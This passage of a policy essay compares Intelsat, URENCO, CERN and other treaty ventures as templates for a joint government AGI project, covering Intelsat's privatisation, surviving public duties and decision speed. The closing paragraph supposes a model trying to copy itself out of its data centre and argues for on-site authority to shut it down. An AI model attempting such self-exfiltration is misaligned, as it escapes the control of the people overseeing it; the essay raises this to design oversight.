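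The others would therefore probably have to bargain. They could offer Norland the $40 billion in instalments, along with spare parts and some new chips, if it let inspectors in and trained nothing larger than the model it had taken. Rewarding the theft would be unpopular and might encourage more thefts. But an uninspected copy of a dangerous model could cost them much more than $40 billion, so the treaty should let them make such an offer by a two-thirds vote, with no veto for any of Norland's former allies.

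## Selling the venture to private owners

Most of the joint airlines ended when their owners fell out, but Intelsat's members stayed together for 37 years and then turned it into an ordinary company. Private investors bought the company for $5 billion in 2005. The United States, which had done the most to create Intelsat, also did the most to end it as a public body. It licensed private rivals, and when they complained about Intelsat's privileges, Congress threatened to shut Intelsat out of much of the American market.

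### A monopoly that nobody could enforce

The 1971 treaty was meant to protect Intelsat from competition. A member that wanted to use other satellites for international public services, such as telephone calls, first had to consult Intelsat. Those satellites had to be technically compatible with Intelsat's and could not cause it "significant economic harm".

The aim was to stop cream-skimming, in which a rival serves only the most profitable routes. Intelsat charged everyone the same rate for the same type of use, so busy routes helped pay for quiet ones. If 90 circuits on busy routes cost $1,000 a month each to provide and ten on quiet routes cost $5,000 each, Intelsat covers its costs by charging $1,400 a month for every circuit. A rival that serves only the busy routes can charge $1,100 and still make a profit, leaving Intelsat with the routes that cost more to serve.

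Katkin describes the rule as a veto for the Assembly of Parties but doubts that Intelsat could have enforced it against a determined member. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* gave the Assembly less power than that, because it let the Assembly express its findings only as recommendations. In practice Intelsat approved several regional systems, including Eutelsat in western Europe, Palapa in Southeast Asia and Arabsat in the Middle East.

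In November 1984 President Reagan declared that separate international satellite systems were "required in the national interest". Two months later Intelsat adopted a resolution urging its members not to take part in any such system between the United States and Europe. All of its 109 members except the United States supported the resolution. But Intelsat never tried to block these systems through the economic-harm procedure, and the American regulator, the FCC, soon authorised the first one. PanAmSat, a Connecticut company, launched a satellite over the Atlantic in 1988.

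Fibre-optic cables probably did more damage to Intelsat. AT&T completed the first across an ocean in 1988, and a Pacific cable followed in 1991. By 1996, cables carried three times as much ordinary telephone traffic as satellites did between the United States and overseas countries. The economic-harm rule covered only satellites, so even perfect enforcement would not have saved Intelsat's monopoly.

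### Complaints from outside and inside

Intelsat's competitors objected that it paid no tax and that nobody could sue it, demand its documents or seize its assets. One would-be rival accused Intelsat and Comsat of boycotting competing systems, but in 1991 an American appeal court dismissed the antitrust case because both were immune. Competitors also complained about Signatories that issued the licences a rival needed to operate in their countries. This complaint seems the most serious, because a company can compete with a tax-exempt organisation but can't sell anything without a licence.

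Intelsat's management said that Intelsat was at a disadvantage to its competitors. Its director general, Conny Kullman, told Congress in 1998 that Intelsat had to serve remote places that its competitors ignored, charge everyone equally, and seek consensus among 143 members. It could sell satellite capacity but could not sell finished services directly to end customers. Both sides had a point, because Intelsat's immunities saved it money but its public duties were an expense.

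In 1999 the Assembly of Parties resolved to turn Intelsat into a private company. Shortly afterwards the Board of Governors gave seven reasons why the intergovernmental form would not be viable for much longer, which Katkin takes from a New Zealand parliamentary report:

- The cumbersome structure kept prices from responding to the market.
- The owners' liability was unlimited, which made commercial decisions too cautious.
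- Governance was slow, and competitors could watch it.
- Intelsat had limited access to stock markets.
- Members' investment depended on their use.
- It was hard to make money from Intelsat's intellectual property.
- Governments decided who could sell Intelsat's services.

Some of these problems came from Intelsat's own rules, and the members could have fixed them without a sale. They could have added a sentence limiting their liability, for example, or let members invest regardless of how much they used the system. But any reform of the treaty needed ratification by at least two-thirds of the members, and by then creating a new company may have seemed easier. The board also wrote its list after the Assembly had made its decision, so it was defending that decision as well as explaining it.

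The Scottish law professor Francis Lyall warned in *Privatisation and International Telecommunications Organisations* (1995) that privatisation might contradict the founding agreements and could destroy what were really international public utilities. In a later article that Katkin quotes, he called the level playing field "mythical" and doubted that a private Intelsat would be leaner and fitter. His objection has some force, because Intelsat's critics mostly compared it with companies that had no duty to serve poor countries.

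### What Congress threatened

The US House of Representatives voted 403–16 for a privatisation bill in 1998, but the Senate didn't take it up. In March 2000 Congress passed a similar law, the ORBIT Act, although the State Department had advised that legislation was unnecessary.

The Act required Intelsat to become a shareholder-owned company under one country's law, give up its immunities, and sell enough shares to the public to dilute the former Signatories' ownership. Any intergovernmental body that remained could not own any shares. Until Intelsat met all the conditions, it could not expand its services to and from the United States. If it missed the deadlines, it would lose the American market for everything except a few core services, such as public telephone calls. This was a serious threat because the United States was still Intelsat's largest user. If Intelsat complied, it would be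 allowed to sell services within the United States, including satellite television.

The Act probably influenced the terms of the privatisation more than the decision to privatise. The Assembly had already passed its resolution, and a new company owned by the Signatories had applied for American licences two months before the Act became law. But American pressure began long before the Act. The United States had authorised rivals in the 1980s, lobbied for privatisation for more than five years, and led the campaign for the 1999 resolution.

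The Assembly approved the final terms unanimously in November 2000. Many developing countries relied on Intelsat for their links to the outside world and distrusted the plan, but they had no practical way to keep the old organisation going without American customers. They settled for written guarantees and a small treaty organisation to enforce them.

### From Signatories to private equity

On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites and almost everything else it owned, worth about $3 billion, to Intelsat Ltd, a holding company in Bermuda. A Delaware subsidiary held most of the satellite licences. The former Signatories became ordinary shareholders. Private bodies held about 70 per cent of the equity and government-owned bodies held the rest.

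The treaty amendments that authorised the privatisation entered into force only in November 2004, after 96 governments had ratified them. The 1971 text allowed at most eighteen months, so the members had presumably relaxed that limit. By then the private company had run the satellites for more than three years. If a treaty requires ratification before a sale, it should also forbid the transfer of any assets until ratification is complete.

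Intelsat's public share offering never took place. Congress extended the deadline twice, then allowed a private sale instead. In January 2005 a group of private equity funds paid $3 billion in cash and assumed $2 billion of debt. Much of that debt was apparently new, since Intelsat had sold $2.55 billion of notes earlier that week. Private equity deals commonly leave the acquired company with new debt, which it has to repay out of what its customers pay.

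The sale also removed an embarrassment for the Pentagon, whose officials had objected to using satellites that Iraq and Iran partly owned.

### The organisation left behind

The remaining treaty organisation, ITSO, has an assembly of governments and a director general, but no satellites. It must ensure that the company keeps three promises: to maintain worldwide coverage and connections, to give every country access without discrimination, and to serve "lifeline" customers, mostly in poor countries that depend heavily on Intelsat.

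A member country qualified for lifeline protection if it had an annual income per person below about $755 or fewer than three telephone lines per hundred people. Sixty-nine countries qualified on these grounds at the start. Others qualified because they had no affordable alternative to Intelsat. Their contracts generally held prices for existing services at pre-privatisation levels until 2013, and customers had to commit to only one year at a time.

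Most of this depended on a Public Services Agreement between ITSO and the company. Kullman signed it for both sides, first as director general of the old organisation and moments later as chief executive of the new company. This was less improper than it sounds, because governments had negotiated the text, but nobody had drafted it to protect ITSO against an unwilling company.

Money became the main dispute. The agreement leaves ITSO's director general and the company's chief executive to negotiate ITSO's funding in good faith. ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025) alleges that Intelsat ignored the agreed formula and paid less than the budget governments had approved. ITSO is a party to this dispute, but the weakness is plain from the agreement itself, which makes the supervisor negotiate its budget with the company it supervises.

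### Bankruptcy and another sale

In 2005 Katkin expected Intelsat's public duties to survive even if the company failed. That expectation was tested in May 2020, when Intelsat sought bankruptcy protection. By then it had changed private equity owners, bought its old rival PanAmSat, and built up about $15 billion of debt.

ITSO had begun arbitration over its funding in late 2019, but Intelsat's bankruptcy stopped the case before a final ruling. Some member states had to lend ITSO money to keep it running. Intelsat argued that the Public Services Agreement was an executory contract, meaning that both sides still had duties to perform. American law lets a bankrupt company reject such contracts, so Intelsat could have ended both its public service duties and its obligation to fund ITSO.

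Intelsat failed to escape the agreement, but no court ruled on its argument. ITSO replies that it owes Intelsat nothing under the agreement, and that only governments can end it. Intelsat's duties also rest on the treaty and on a 2008 decision by the FCC, which licenses many of its satellites. The FCC decision probably protected ITSO more than the agreement did, because Intelsat could hardly operate without its licences.

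Intelsat left bankruptcy in February 2022 with its former creditors as owners. Intelsat says it had promised them a deal that would let them cash out within five years. SES, a Luxembourg satellite company, offered $3.1 billion for Intelsat in April 2024 and announced in July 2025 that it had completed the purchase (SES 2025). The Luxembourg state and two public banks hold a third of SES's votes, so a government again owns part of Intelsat, though not on behalf of other governments.

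### Did the public duties survive?

SES still has a legal duty to provide worldwide coverage and equal access, and ITSO now oversees its compliance. The FCC confirmed this duty when it approved the sale. Britain, which handles some of the satellite registrations, had not yet done so in October 2025.

The lifeline duty has become much weaker. The treaty still requires the company to serve these customers, but the contracts that protected their prices have ended. ITSO says it cannot penalize the company for neglecting any of its duties, and it can't be sure it could afford arbitration. Lyall (2004) asked how robust the safeguards were. So far, they have shown that they can survive a hostile owner but can do little to make that owner fulfil its duties.

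The members made one useful repair in 2007, when they amended the treaty to cover the orbital positions and radio frequencies that the old Intelsat had passed on to the company. If the company goes bankrupt, gives up these frequencies or misuses them, the United States and Britain may license them only to operators that have signed their own public services agreement, so the duty passes to the next user. But the amendment took almost ten years to enter into force, and the frequencies can be lost if they go unused for too long.

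ITSO's *Tentative Working Agenda/AP-42* (2026) lists issues that were still open this autumn: a funding agreement with SES, possible changes to the Public Services Agreement, and the old question of whether a bankrupt operator could reject that agreement. According to Belzamine's *Télécommunications : la France défend le maintien de la couverture satellitaire mondiale*, France expressed concern in October about the future of Intelsat 18 after December 2026. The satellite is essential to France's overseas territories.

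Two similar organisations also became companies. Inmarsat, which served ships, was privatised in 1999 and now belongs to the American company Viasat. Its treaty body also supervises other providers of maritime distress services. Eutelsat was privatised in 2001 and later bought the satellite operator OneWeb. Eutelsat and its treaty body have amended their public services agreement seven times.

### Duties that an AI company shouldn't hold alone

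Governments might sell a joint AI venture to raise money for the next training run, or because private labs have overtaken it. The sale could end any duty that rests only on the venture's statutes or its members' votes.

| Duty | What a new owner would want | What could outlast the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Access for members | To drop unprofitable customers | Licence conditions in several countries |
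| Safety limits | To keep up with competitors | Laws and inspections that cover every developer |
| Profit sharing | To keep the profits | A separate fund, set up before the sale |

Access to the company's models should be a condition of permission to run the data centres, so that each new owner is bound by it. The condition should cover the best model the company sells, at a price tied to what other customers pay. Intelsat's lifeline contracts mainly protected existing services, which was reasonable for telephone circuits. But a twelve-year right to use today's AI model would soon be worth very little.

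The country that issues a licence can also change it. Some governments feared that the United States would order the privatised Intelsat to cut off service to America's enemies. Katkin thought this unlikely, partly because of American commitments at the World Trade Organization. I am less confident about AI, because its military value gives a host government a much stronger reason to restrict exports. Licensing data centres in several countries would help, provided the company can't withdraw the newest models from them.

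Safety limits need to apply to the company's competitors too. Intelsat's managers argued for privatisation on the grounds that it had public duties its rivals didn't. An AI company that had to pause while other labs kept training would make the same complaint and have a stronger case. Governments would also lose their votes on when to pause once they sold their shares, so they need laws and inspectors in place before the sale.

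Profit sharing is the duty most easily lost in a sale. A country with Intelsat's minimum share of 0.05 per cent would have received about $1.5 million from the $3 billion cash sale in 2005, and nothing afterwards. If an AI venture is meant to share the gains from AGI for decades, its members should put some of the shares in a fund so that no government can sell them for quick cash.

The supervisor also needs its own income. The ORBIT Act prevented ITSO from owning shares, but 1 per cent of the cash from the 2005 sale would have given it $30 million, nearly fifty times the fund it later had for legal disputes. An AI supervisor could receive a similar share of sale proceeds as an endowment, or a fee from every licensed developer, so that no single company could cut off its funding.

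### How one member could force a sale

The United States could push Intelsat towards privatisation without a majority of votes because it controlled access to a market that Intelsat depended on. Any member with a large enough market could put the same pressure on an AI venture, whatever its voting rules.

MacAskill's plan relies on members not training frontier models outside the project. American labs would have a strong interest in ending that restriction, and Congress might side with them, as it did with Intelsat's rivals. Objections from over a hundred governments did not change the American decision in 1984 to allow competitors to Intelsat.

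It would still be worth requiring that, say, two-thirds of the members other than the largest consent to a sale. But that wouldn't be enough, because if the venture is about to lose its main market, its members may decide that selling is their best remaining option. The other members would need a threat of their own, such as refusing to supply chip-making equipment if the United States broke the agreement.

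The smaller members should also settle the conditions of any sale in the founding treaty, while the largest member still wants their money and chips. The new owner should have to accept the access duties, and the members should not hand over the model weights until the safety laws are in force and the supervisor is funded. Buyers may refuse such terms, as they did when the Dutch government set strict conditions for selling URENCO. If they refuse, the members would keep the venture, which is better than selling it without the conditions.

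## Judging whether a company decides faster

In 1999 Intelsat's board gave slow governance as one reason for turning Intelsat into an ordinary company, even though it already had customers, investors and a board with weighted votes. This weakens the case for Intelsat as a quick way to run a joint AI project.

The case for speed needs four premises:

1. Intergovernmental bodies are slow because of their decision rules, such as unanimity.
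2. A company form replaces those rules for most decisions.
3. Governments respect the separation when the stakes are high.
4. The speed gained is enough to keep up with private AI labs.

Tony Benn, then Britain's technology minister, made part of this argument for URENCO in December 1969. When an MP compared the planned company with Concorde and Jaguar, two aircraft that governments developed jointly, Benn answered that URENCO would be an industrial organisation with "the necessary minimum of Government supervision" (Hansard, 1969).

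### What to measure

An organisation can be quick to set up but slow to run, so we need at least three measures of speed. Founding time runs from the first formal step between governments to the day the venture legally exists. Building time runs from the decision to make a product until the product works. The time to change course runs from a serious proposal until the change takes effect. The table includes CERN as a conventional intergovernmental body and SpaceX as a private rival.

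| | Founding | Decision to working product | Changing course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | 22 months (1962–64) | 12 months (Early Bird) | About 7 years (privatisation) |
| URENCO | 32 months (1968–71) | About 2 years (American expansion, 2023–25) | At least 21 months (sharing centrifuge technology with Areva) |
| Eurochemic | Start date unclear; 19 months from signature to entry into force | 8½ years (1957–66) | No dated case |
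| Arianespace | About 2 years (1978–80) | 9½ years (Ariane 6) | Unfinished (reusable rockets) |
| CERN | 33 months (1951–54) | 4 years (first accelerator, 1953–57) | About 2 months (new accelerator design, 1952) |
| SpaceX | No treaty needed | Just under 5 years (Falcon 9, 2005–10) | Under a year (Starship from carbon fibre to steel, to first test flight) |

URENCO's founding time runs from a declaration of principles, which the campaign group WISE dates to November 1968. The dates for its building time come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026). URENCO announced its American expansion in 2023, and the first new group of centrifuges started operating in May 2025. A second new production line at Almelo, approved in 2025, is not due until 2030.

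These are single cases, not averages. The governments that ordered Ariane 6 are more responsible for the 9½ years it took than Arianespace, which only sells the launches. CERN looks much slower on later machines. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994, and the first beam went round in September 2008. The biggest gap in the evidence is on ordinary board decisions, such as approving a contract or setting a price. The argument for a company depends mostly on those decisions, but their dates are rarely public.

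Company form made no obvious difference to how long governments took to ratify. After signing, they took 15 months to bring into force the convention for CERN, a laboratory, compared with 16 for URENCO's treaty, 18 for Intelsat's permanent agreements and 19 for Eurochemic's convention. Intelsat's interim agreement took effect on the day it opened for signature because governments could apply it provisionally. A laboratory can also start quickly under a provisional agreement. CERN's founders signed one in February 1952 and had a working council by May.

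### Do voting rules make governments slow?

Unanimity quickly becomes harder to reach as a group grows. If each member independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a proposal as it stands, three members will all accept it 86 per cent of the time, twelve members 54 per cent of the time, and 143 members less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Real organisations reach agreement far more often because their members bargain, but bargaining takes time, and anyone who holds out can ask for something in return for agreeing. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this point in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962).

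Much of the statistical evidence comes from the European Union, which has changed both its size and its voting rules while passing thousands of laws. Heiner Schulz and Thomas König found in 2000 that proposals passed faster when a qualified majority of governments was enough, and more slowly when the European Parliament had a larger role. Robin Hertz and Dirk Leuffen, in *Too Big to Run?* (2011), found that decisions slowed as more countries joined. For *Time to React* (2014), Heidi Hardt interviewed officials at organisations that send peace missions and concluded that personal relationships between diplomats did more to speed up decisions than the formal rules did.

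So voting rules probably affect how fast a body decides, as do its size and habits. But an intergovernmental body doesn't have to use slow rules. CERN's council decides most questions by simple majority, whereas the governments supervising URENCO must agree unanimously. In August 1952 some of CERN's accelerator designers visited the Brookhaven laboratory in New York and learned of a better way to focus a beam. By October the council had replaced its original design with one for a machine more than twice as powerful.

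CERN and Eurochemic are useful to compare because twelve governments founded each of them in the 1950s. CERN had its first accelerator working four years after its convention was signed, and a second, much larger one after a little over six. Eurochemic's plant took eight and a half years. The comparison is rough, since CERN had begun design work under its provisional agreement and never had to find customers, but it doesn't support the idea that the company form saves time.

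### What a board can do alone

The best evidence for the company form is how much a board can do without asking governments. Comsat ordered the Early Bird satellite before Intelsat existed. URENCO's main board approved its New Mexico plant in about July 2006, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the plant opened four years later. URENCO's *Annual report and accounts 2025* describes expansions at three sites, all so far on schedule and within budget. In 2025 URENCO also signed its largest ever contract, with the French electricity company EDF.

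At a single meeting, while Congress was considering a law to privatise Intelsat, the company's board bought another satellite as ordinary business. The dispute with a member state was a different matter, so the board also began calling an emergency meeting of all 143 member countries to examine whether the law would break the United States' treaty obligations, according to SpaceRef.

Intelsat found it harder to transfer satellites to another company than to buy them. In February 1998 a working party agreed to move six satellites to a new private company in the Netherlands. Governments then had to consider the plan at an extraordinary assembly in Brazil, according to SpaceDaily's *Agreement Reached on Intelsat* (1998).

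Kullman, Intelsat's director general, told Congress later that year that seeking consensus among its 143 members "takes time" (Katkin quotes the testimony). This is strong evidence against the claim that a commercial structure is enough for fast decisions, because Kullman led the organisation that writers on AI want to copy.

Kullman gave no figures, however, and he had a reason to stress Intelsat's handicaps because he was defending it against its rivals' complaints. Intelsat's board could also vote when it failed to agree. According to Forethought, the early committee had also reached most of its decisions unanimously, and nobody cites the Intelsat of the 1960s as an example of delay. Consensus was evidently much easier among the nineteen shareholders of 1964, one of which held 61 per cent, than among 143.

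Even a board that makes most decisions alone may not save much time. Suppose an AI venture needs 32 decisions, one after another, to release a model. The board makes 30 of them at two days each, and governments make the other two at sixty days each. The total is 180 days, and governments account for two-thirds of it. Moving one decision from governments to the board would save 58 days, compared with 30 days if the board worked twice as fast.

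This is a problem for MacAskill's plan because deployment counts as a major decision in Forethought's 2026 paper. The release of a new model, where speed matters most for competing with other labs, would therefore go through the slow procedure. MacAskill expects most other decisions to be swift because the United States could make them alone, but a conventional organisation that gave one member a majority could have the same speed.

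### When governments step in

URENCO's contract to supply Brazil is the clearest dated case of governments holding up a sale. The CIA (1978) reported that in early 1978 the Dutch parliament demanded a new safeguards agreement before any uranium left for Brazil. Benn, by then energy secretary, said in March that Britain saw no need for a veto (Hansard, 1978). In May a Foreign Office minister still described "prolonged discussions" with the Dutch, German and Brazilian governments (Hansard, 1978). The Netherlands and Brazil exchanged notes on safeguards on 1 September (Tractatenblad, 1978).

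The notes came seven months after the demand, and the argument had begun long before that. But URENCO wasn't due to start deliveries until 1981, so the customer may have lost nothing. An AI customer would be less patient, because a seven-month-old model may already have a better competitor.

Governments also stayed involved in decisions they had promised to give up. The 1969 plan left any expansion beyond 350 tonnes a year to the companies. URENCO had passed that level by 1979, when it produced about 390 tonnes (Hansard 1980). Yet in February 1979 Benn told parliament that the three governments had agreed to increase capacity to 600 tonnes at Almelo and 400 at Capenhurst, and that URENCO would have to consult them before any later extension (Hansard 1979). The Dutch parliament had voted on the Almelo expansion a year earlier.

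Public bodies held shares in URENCO, so a defender of the company form could fairly say that the governments were acting as owners. But that weakens the separation, because a government that is both supervisor and shareholder has two ways to intervene. The company gains little from a rule that blocks only one of them.

The centrifuge deal with Areva took longer. The European Commission (2004) approved it in October 2004. The four governments signed their treaty the following July, and it came into force on 1 July 2006, according to the *Treaty of Cardiff* (2005). In between, some Dutch members of parliament asked for a debate, which pushed the expected completion back to at least February, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The venture took effect on 3 July 2006 (Areva (2006)), almost 21 months after the Commission's approval. (Urenco's *Annual Report 2022* dates the competition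 clearance to July 2006, presumably when the companies had met its conditions.)

Governments caused no visible delay when URENCO's board approved the New Mexico plant that same summer. They had dealt with the politics fourteen years earlier, in the Treaty of Washington. The recent expansions seem to have gone smoothly too, though the public record doesn't show whether URENCO had to consult governments about them.

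Governments can also be very quick, as the Dutch government showed when it supported Britain's submarine fuel request the same day. The cabinet said it couldn't publish further details and gave no sign of asking parliament for approval, according to *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program*. The Dutch parliament had slowed both the Brazilian contract and the Areva deal, so leaving it out saves time but reduces public scrutiny.

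Arianespace offers fewer cases with known dates. In April 2022 it sold Amazon 18 launches on Ariane 6, with no public sign that governments delayed the sale. But governments never formally approved the clause on cheaper subcontractors for Ariane 6, because it threatened jobs at home.

Governments seem to leave a company alone when it buys equipment or signs customers they have already accepted. They step in over new countries, secret technology and factory jobs. Releasing an advanced AI model could involve all three, so an AI company should expect more interference than URENCO had.

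### Other reasons Intelsat was fast

Early Intelsat had few negotiators, one dominant state, a large technical lead and no satellite rival. Any of these could explain its speed, even if the company form made no difference. Comparing pairs of cases can separate the effects of some of these factors.

| Pair | What was similar | What differed | Quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN and Eurochemic | Twelve governments, 1950s | Laboratory or company | CERN |
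| Intelsat in 1964 and 1998 | Commercial business, weighted votes | Size, American dominance, competition | 1964 |
| Intelsat before and after July 2001 | Satellites and most customers | Treaty organisation or private company | Probably after |
| Ariane 6 and Vulcan | Large new rockets, both begun in response to SpaceX | Government programme or private joint venture | Vulcan, by ten months |

Intelsat had much the same commercial purpose in 1998 as in 1964, so its slowness by 1998 must have come mostly from other changes. It had far more members, and the United States could no longer carry a decision with one or two allies. These changes happened together, so comparing the two dates can't show which mattered more. URENCO offers a little more evidence, since it has only three members and none is dominant. It still took months or years over politically difficult decisions, so a small membership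 isn't enough for fast decisions.

Intelsat's privatisation is the best test of the company form, because it changed the form while the satellites stayed the same. In 2002, a year after privatisation, the new company bought most of the facilities and licences of Comsat, which had sold Intelsat's services to American customers. Under the old treaty, the purchase would probably have taken years to negotiate. But privatisation ended the old ban on selling directly to end users as well as the slow way of deciding. Intelsat's members could have lifted that ban without selling the company.

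Intelsat's restructuring took about seven years. Gleason told Congress in 1997 that the talks "have not moved swiftly or smoothly" (*International Satellite Communications and the International Satellite Organizations, INTELSAT and Inmarsat*). After the Assembly approved the final plan, Intelsat waited another eight months so that some countries could pass the necessary laws, according to SpaceNews.

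Private ownership should not get too much credit for speed. United Launch Alliance, a private company, announced its Vulcan rocket in April 2015 and first flew it in January 2024, almost nine years later. Ariane 6, with its many governments and national work shares, took only ten months longer. Much of SpaceX's speed therefore comes from SpaceX itself rather than from private ownership.

Existing technology seems to affect building time more than legal form does. Hughes had built a geostationary satellite for NASA before it built Early Bird, and URENCO's recent expansions add centrifuges to working plants. Eurochemic, by contrast, had to train its staff while it built its plant. Intelsat's monopoly better explains why it could survive slow decisions than why it was fast. An AI venture that hired an existing lab would start with the lab's technology and staff, as would a government agency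 that did the same.

### The pace of AI releases

The leading private labs released new versions of their main models every few months between spring 2025 and early 2026.

| Developer | Releases | Weeks between them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), 4.1 (August), 4.5 (November), 4.6 (February 2026) | 11, 16, 10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) | 14, 4 |
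| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), Gemini 3 Pro (November), Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 34, 13 |

The median gap between model releases is 13 weeks. At that pace, a rival lab would have released about seven models in the time governments took to found Intelsat, another seven while URENCO waited to complete the Areva deal, and two during the 1978 argument over Brazil. Even procedures designed to be quick, such as Ariane's ten-week limit on objections and Intelsat's sixty-day rule, would each take up most of a release cycle.

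The comparison is somewhat unfair to the joint ventures. Labs work on several models at once, so a 13-week gap doesn't mean a model takes 13 weeks to make, and some of these releases were modest improvements. A joint lab could also overlap its projects, so that a slow vote on one model wouldn't stop work on the next. Physical construction takes time for everyone, but private AI companies have been quick at that too. In 2024 xAI said it had built a large data centre in Memphis in 122 days, helped by an existing factory building.

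A joint venture could probably match the labs on engineering if it hired one of them and left it alone, but it would fall behind if governments voted on each release. Governments could instead agree on safety tests in advance and let the board release any model that passed, much as Ariane's sales went ahead unless governments objected. But a new model may be dangerous in a way the tests don't cover, and governments would then want to vote on releases again.

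On this evidence, a treaty-chartered company saves some time on ordinary business, but it would still decide more slowly than private labs on the matters governments care about most. On speed, Bostrom seems right to prefer ordinary corporations if AGI is near, whatever other problems that preference has.

### If nobody else can train

MacAskill reasonably replies that a venture with his proposed monopoly on frontier training doesn't need to match anyone's speed. A delay of several months would cost money and postpone benefits, but it could leave more time for safety work.

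The reply depends on the monopoly existing before the delays begin. URENCO and CERN each took nearly three years to found, and private labs would keep training during negotiations that long unless governments stopped them first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests a faster route in the United States. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. Using these powers might amount to a ban on frontier training outside a government project.

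That would solve the timing problem for American labs but not for labs in China. It would also give the United States a national monopoly before its allies had signed anything, although the purpose of a joint project was to keep AGI from being controlled by one country. The allies would then be negotiating to join a project that already existed.

A monopoly also has to last. Governments would need to detect secret training and keep lowering the size limit on training runs as better methods made small runs more powerful. If they failed, the venture would be racing competitors again, using slow procedures it had adopted because it expected no competition.

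Some decisions would still be too urgent to wait for a board or a committee of governments to meet. If engineers found that a model was trying to copy itself out of the data centre, they would need to stop it within minutes. The founders would therefore have to give people on site the authority to shut a model down first and explain afterwards.
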